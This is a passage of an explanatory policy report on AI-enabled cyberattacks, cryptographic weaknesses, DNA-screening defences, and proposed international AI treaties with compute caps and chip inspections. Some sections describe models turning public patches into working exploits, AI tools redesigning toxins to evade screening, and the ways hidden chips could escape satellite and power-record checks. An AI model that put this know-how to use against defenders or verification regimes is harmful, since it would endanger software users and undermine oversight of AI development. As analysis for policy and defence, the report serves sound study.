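The main shortage is people to fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and that some asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, businesses using one of Anthropic's public models patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. A better model doesn't give volunteers more time, so paying maintainers might achieve more than another round of scanning.

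### When attackers learn of a fix before users install it

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than website owners. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

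Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left unpatched, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Limiting access was a crude defence, but the websites could do it at once, without a patch or an advanced model.

Firefox has a related problem. Its developers work in public, so outsiders can sometimes see a repair before the update reaches users. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview could produce working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and from 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

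Security researchers usually wait about 45 days after a patch before they publish details of a flaw, so that users have time to update. This wait protects users much less if a model can work out the flaw from the patch. Attackers now have a chance to exploit each flaw soon after its patch appears, before users have installed it, and the surge in patches gives them many more such chances. Giving defenders a head start in finding flaws doesn't solve this problem, although faster and automatic updates would help. Keeping a fix private until the update is ready would also help, but that is awkward for projects whose volunteers work in the open.

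### Withholding a discovery that others can make

A weakness in widely used cryptography is harder to repair than a flaw in one program, because a great many programs may depend on the same mathematics. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

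The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency shares this view and confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

They also do not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch.

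If only one company had made the discovery, perhaps by luck, secrecy might have protected everyone for years. Two separate discoveries suggest that other developers can make it once they have similar models. Suppose there are n such developers and each has a probability p of finding the weakness in any month. The chance that none of them has found it after m months is

$$(1 - p)^{n \times m}$$

if their discoveries are independent. With five developers and a 5% monthly chance for each, the secret has a 21% chance of lasting six months and a 5% chance of lasting a year. With only two developers, it has a 54% chance of lasting six months. These numbers are invented, and developers that use similar methods may well succeed at about the same time, but they show why withholding is better suited to a quick switch than to a slow one.

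The announcement also has a drawback, because it alerts other researchers that there is something to find, as the release of o1-preview did. But without an announcement, few organisations would hurry to replace encryption that seemed to work. Making the announcement without naming any algorithms is a reasonable compromise, although it leaves most organisations unable to tell which of their systems to replace first.

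Switching also can't protect old messages. If the weaknesses make decryption possible, anyone who has recorded encrypted traffic could read it later.

Fortunately, replacement cryptographic methods already exist. The US standards agency, NIST, was worried about quantum computers, so it began looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. Nobody could have done that work in the few months that secrecy may last. The standards are a good example of resilience, the capacity to withstand harm whatever its source, because a defence against one technology turned out to help against another.

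The new standards may not be safe for ever either. On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some problems in lattice cryptography, the type of mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue the switch. NIST said it remained confident in the standards. Organisations would be wise to make their encryption easy to replace, because they may have to switch again.

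### Slower defences in biology

Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' lead may have been enough for the owners of important software after Mythos. Biological defences take much longer to prepare, so a government that waits to stockpile protective equipment until a model can help someone make a pathogen will have started too late.

Screening DNA orders shows how slow even a fairly cheap measure can be. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This controls access to a physical material, so it works whichever AI model the customer used. But customers can go to a company that screens less carefully or not at all.

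The US government published voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA in 2010. A 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

Some biological defences are software, which can be improved and distributed faster than masks or vaccines. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the programs used to screen DNA orders missed many of them. The researchers had worked with DNA companies to improve the programs before publishing. Vaccines take longer. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and factories then had to make billions of doses.

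### How long the buffer needs to be

Toner's adaptation buffer, the time before a dangerous capability spreads widely, doesn't have to be long if defenders can protect people gradually. Suppose they repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers every three months. If attackers get the capability after four months, 40% of the computers that were vulnerable at the start are still exposed. If attackers get it after six months, only 25% are, because defenders have used the two extra months to protect another 15%.

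Delaying a capability's spread helps less when a defence works only once it is complete. Suppose a country needs three years to build a vaccine factory. Whether the capability spreads after four months or six, the factory won't be ready. The two-month delay still shortens the dangerous period from 32 months to 30, as long as construction has started and continues. If officials instead use the delay to put off construction by two months, the dangerous period still lasts 32 months and only starts later.

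The reply also depends on the delay not slowing the defenders, but restricting a model keeps it from many of them too. Suppose that defenders repair half of the remaining computers every three months under wide access, but every six months under narrow access. If wide access delays attackers by four months and narrow access by six, 40% of the computers are still exposed when attacks begin under wide access, compared with 50% under narrow access. A longer delay can therefore leave people worse off if too few defenders can use the model in that time. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. At the time, about 200 organisations had been admitted to Glasswing or were about to join.

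## International agreements on AI, existing and proposed

No international agreement limits how capable an AI model may be or gives foreign inspectors the right to examine one. Governments have created bodies to study and discuss AI, made voluntary declarations and negotiated one treaty, which concerns human rights. Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements. Most rely on counting chips, so they must account for the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability.

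### What governments have agreed

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise research without recommending particular policies. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July, gives governments a place to talk but can't impose rules on them. Before the meeting, UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants, wrote that a dialogue made sense but a binding global regime was not imminent.

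The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it that day. Countries that ratify it must make sure AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, give people a way to complain, and report on what they have done. They must also consider whether to ban some uses. But the treaty sets no limit on what models can do, exempts national security, leaves out defence, and lets each government choose how to apply its principles to private companies. A country can leave on about three months' notice.

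The AI summits have produced only voluntary declarations. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and governments planned to define levels of severe risk before the Paris summit in February 2025. The Paris statement did not define them, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The summits' most useful result is probably the network of government safety institutes that now test models.

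China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. The proposal emphasised coordination and help for developing countries rather than limits on what members could build.

### What the United States and China have said

In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the United States and China would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). *Superintelligence Strategy* had argued that the two governments shared an interest in keeping AI from such actors. But the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and then Kimi K3.1 Pro after Bessent spoke, so if a protocol exists, it has not stopped Chinese developers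 from releasing very capable models to everyone.

After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It doesn't require either government to slow its AI development or let the other check its work.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Most of what the public knows about the result comes from what officials said afterwards:

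- Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*.
- China's official account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".
- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

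When Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House recorded the agreement in its written account of the meeting. An unwritten understanding may also influence how officials behave, but each side can later remember it differently.

### Inspections in return for chips

The nuclear regime pairs an inspection agency with a treaty that limits what members may export. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed the same combination for AI. Each country would first regulate its own developers. A company planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations would notify its government, assess the risks and let outsiders test the model. An International AI Agency would write common standards and check that governments enforced them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members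 could export large numbers of advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant.

Inspectors would begin with remote checks. For example, they could send a problem to a randomly chosen chip, and a late answer would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. This check would not show them what the chip was computing. Later they might visit the largest data centres and examine a sample of chips for tampering. Belfield expected this to take a long time, since the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on its model for inspections.

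A country that broke the rules or stayed out would get no new chips until it complied. Belfield thought this would work because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile and few companies can make them. Each item on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chipmaking have one to three.

This penalty is weaker than it looked in 2024. Belfield expected the agency to start with American allies and leave China out, and described smuggling as fairly insignificant. Epoch AI has since estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute, and the Chinese government has refused chips that the United States was willing to sell. The threat might still persuade countries in the Gulf or South-East Asia, which can't make their own advanced AI chips.

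Belfield's threshold would also rise over time so that it covered only a few companies. Like Amodei's, it would therefore miss later developers that reached today's most dangerous capabilities with less compute.

### A ceiling on training compute

Other researchers would ban large training runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several such proposals. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would cap training runs at 10²¹ operations. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about twice that much compute to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay on topic. Member governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the cap. They would also report their own large concentrations of hardware and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the cap.

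Researchers disagree widely about how much computation to allow in training an AI model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numerical limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations, with on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, fines and the seizure of illegal chips. A 2025 plan that Miotti also helped write would require licences above 10²⁵ and ban only runs above 10²⁷, a million times the ceiling in the 2023 treaty. Nobody can say how much compute makes a model dangerous, so each proposed limit depends considerably on how much economic benefit its author would give up for safety.

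Some plans would let a joint international laboratory exceed the ceiling. This exemption would offer countries a share in the most advanced models and might attract good engineers to the institution that oversees them. But if the danger is that nobody knows how to control such a model, an international laboratory would face the same danger. Scholefield and colleagues propose no exemption.

### A pause triggered by tests

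Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which government safety institutes would set a compute threshold, and developers above it would need audits of their models, security and management. The institutes would have access to a model's inner workings and test it several times during training. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to pause the project. The treaty would also cover military models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

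A government that doubts the danger might find this easier to sign than a ban, because it would give up little unless a test went badly. But the agreement would then depend on the tests, which are still immature. Small changes in how testers word a question can greatly change a model's score, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests can't certify a model as safe.

A worrying test result can also be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests first choosing the evidence that would persuade policymakers and then designing a test to produce it, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts do better with a model's help than without it.

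The institutes would also need to trust one another. Each might be able to examine only models developed in its own country, so the United States and China would have to accept each other's test results. That seems a long way off, since the White House has asked American developers to make even Britain's institute wait.

### The draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote a full treaty text with fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop development until researchers can make such systems safe, which they think could take decades.

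The proposed treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would each need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models, including those whose weights are already public, but further training of them could use no more than 10²³ operations. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

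Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would give countries 120 days from when it takes effect to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in declared buildings that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual owns that many. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or easier to train. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers and tracking where they worked, and whistleblowers would get asylum.

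A government that suspected a secret project could request an inspection, which would begin within 24 hours of approval by an Executive Council. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies as well.

The penalties begin with closer monitoring, the surrender of chips, and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked if it resumed dangerous work. These terms are much harsher than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because Scher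 and colleagues wanted to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from that treaty.

| Proposal | Threshold | Inspection | Penalty | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | 10²⁶ operations, rising over time | Remote checks, later visits to data centres | No new advanced chips | No new advanced chips |
| Miotti and Wasil | Ban above 10²¹, with yearly reviews | Governments report their own hardware until an agency exists | Left to the agency | Members may withdraw |
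| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes decide | Model tests, audits, site visits | A pause in development | No exit clause |
| Scher and colleagues | Approval above 10²², ban above 10²⁴ | Inspectors at declared sites, inspections on suspicion, intelligence | Sanctions, sabotage, military strikes | 12 months' notice and loss of chips |

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent for military enforcement. The precedent is discouraging because the attacks also ended inspections at those sites. Bombing data centres in China or the United States would be far more dangerous, since both have nuclear weapons.

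### A worked example of a compute cap

The limits of 10²⁴ operations and 16 chips are meant to work together. If a training run needs T operations, it takes

$$t = \frac{T}{N \times s \times u}$$

seconds, where N is the number of chips, s is each chip's maximum speed in operations per second, and u is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, and Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of this. Sixteen H100s would then take about 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach 10²⁴ operations. Someone with the largest group of chips allowed outside a declared site could cross the line, but only very slowly.

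Better algorithms undermine this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If research continued at that rate, a capability that needed 10²⁴ operations when the treaty took effect would need fewer each year, as the table shows.

| Years later | Operations needed | Time with 16 H100s | Time with 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
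| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years | 12 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 4 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks | 31 hours |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 10 hours |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 70 minutes |

After about 4.2 years, training a model with the capability would take fewer than 10²² operations, so developers would not need approval for the training run or even have to report it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design used in nearly all language models, alone cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of seven.

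Governments could lower the limits as algorithms improved. To keep the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Officials would soon have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible. They therefore want to restrict research on algorithms instead. If the restrictions made a year's progress take two years, the computation needed for the capability would take about 8.4 years to fall below 10²² operations.

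Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that an agreement had to come before anyone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, because once such a model existed, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. Developers have since released much stronger open-weight models. Any treaty signed now would have to leave those models in circulation, so the remaining danger would be greater than under a treaty signed in November 2025.

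### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten identify three tasks in checking a compute limit. Inspectors have to stop misuse of the chips they know about, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find hidden chips. As the limit falls, finding hidden chips gets much harder, but the first two tasks stay manageable because inspectors can watch individual chips and few factories make them.

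A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling towers, which look odd beside such a small building. In one study, a program that searched satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one in its sample. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

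Electricity records aren't enough to identify small data centres. There may be 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in the world, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100 chips. Many other businesses use that much electricity too.

MIRI's limits are hardest to enforce against secret training, where they matter most. A thousand hidden H100s would exceed its 10²⁴ FLOP threshold in 12 days, and the building that housed them might look like a supermarket from above. Even 10,000 H100s would need about four months to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and satellites have a good chance of spotting a site that size. A higher threshold is easier to verify but allows more capable models.

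Inspectors could also use sales records. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A tenth of those could break the 10²⁴ ban in about three hours if somebody managed to bring them together secretly. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be hard to hide that many chips in one place but can't rule it out. The satellite evidence comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

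If governments tracked every new chip from the factory once an agreement began, they would need to search only once for hidden chips made before then. But each year of delay in starting the agreement would add to the number they had to find.

### Secrets and rivalry

Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that China can't accept an agreement that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. American companies would probably object too, since a rival could save years of work by copying their weights and methods.

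Remote checks that show only whether a chip is busy would partly protect developers' secrets. Inspectors could also repeat a small part of a declared training run on the site's own computers without taking anything away. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids inspectors to remove data, but it also requires developers to disclose all the code and data for runs above 10²² operations. The technical body would then have to share everything it received with the American and Chinese governments. These secrets would at least be less valuable than a frontier developer's, because runs below 10²⁴ operations are far from the frontier. Chinese developers such as Moonshot already publish their weights, so protecting their training methods is probably a bigger obstacle than protecting the weights.

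A harder problem is that perhaps neither government wants an agreement. According to Chatham House, the United States has no reason to constrain its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them itself, and it currently prefers to protect them from regulation. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off two models, so it does not always protect its companies. But it acted alone, under its own law, which supports Chatham House's main point that it has no need of a treaty to constrain them.

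Scher and colleagues reply that both governments would want to stop if they believed that superintelligence might kill everyone, including the winner of the race. They admit that neither is worried enough yet, so their plan could start with small steps, such as setting up emergency contacts, sharing information about data centres and giving advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel announced in September resembles the first step. Such steps might build trust, but they might also let governments claim progress while their companies kept racing.

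Signing an agreement would not guarantee compliance within each country. Chinese local officials have often protected profitable industries from national rules. In the 2010s, for example, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported air pollution until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A provincial government proud of its AI company might likewise under-report training runs.

### Concentrated power and surveillance

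Many people would distrust a system that tracked chips and researchers worldwide, and they would have good reasons to distrust the one in MIRI's draft treaty. The United States and China could change the treaty for every other member. Because no country, including those two, could train models above the ceiling, the draft's limits apply more equally than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it distributes decision-making power less equally. If either government attacked a data centre and claimed that the treaty permitted it, that government could probably block a finding that it had broken the rules.

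Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that it can control, perhaps one to ten people will have more power than anyone has ever had. This argument is convincing only if superintelligence is fairly close. If it is distant or impossible, the treaty creates a powerful surveillance system to prevent something that was not about to happen.

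Power over AI is already concentrated, even without a treaty. UN Today gives the example of Anthropic, which decided without a government mandate or international oversight which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. Governments also have few resources to check what companies tell them. Chatham House contrasts the £100 million Britain committed to its safety institute over two years with the $527 billion analysts expected the largest data-centre companies to invest in 2026. A treaty could therefore shift some power from companies to governments, which may not reassure people who fear their own government more than a technology company.

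### Domestic rules and private auditors

Countries can also adopt similar rules without signing an agreement. GCSP reports that policymakers in very different political systems worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape human control. South Korea's law and a Chinese technical framework both use a threshold of about 10²⁶ operations to help identify models that need extra attention. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York gives them about 72 hours to do so. Many of these measures are recent or voluntary, and some are only drafts.

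Governments could agree on shared reporting rules far more easily than on a halt, because such rules need only what Scott Barrett calls coordination, where each country wants to comply as long as others do. But one country's domestic rules don't bind developers in another.

Private organisations could do some of the checking. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposed that governments license private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar scheme in which accredited auditors compete for business, which gives them a reason to invent better tests. Private auditors could hire specialists whom governments can't afford, and they might work in several countries without a treaty. However, developers could choose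 the most lenient auditor unless the government supervised the auditors closely. Scholefield and colleagues would leave tests for the worst dangers to public bodies, whose staff can get security clearances.

Chatham House expects governments to reach a stronger agreement only after a crisis, when doing nothing would hurt politicians more than cooperating. Negotiators would then have very little time, so having treaty texts and tested inspection methods ready would help. But Scher and colleagues' draft would help little if the crisis came from a model anyone could download, because the draft controls training and would still let people run that model.
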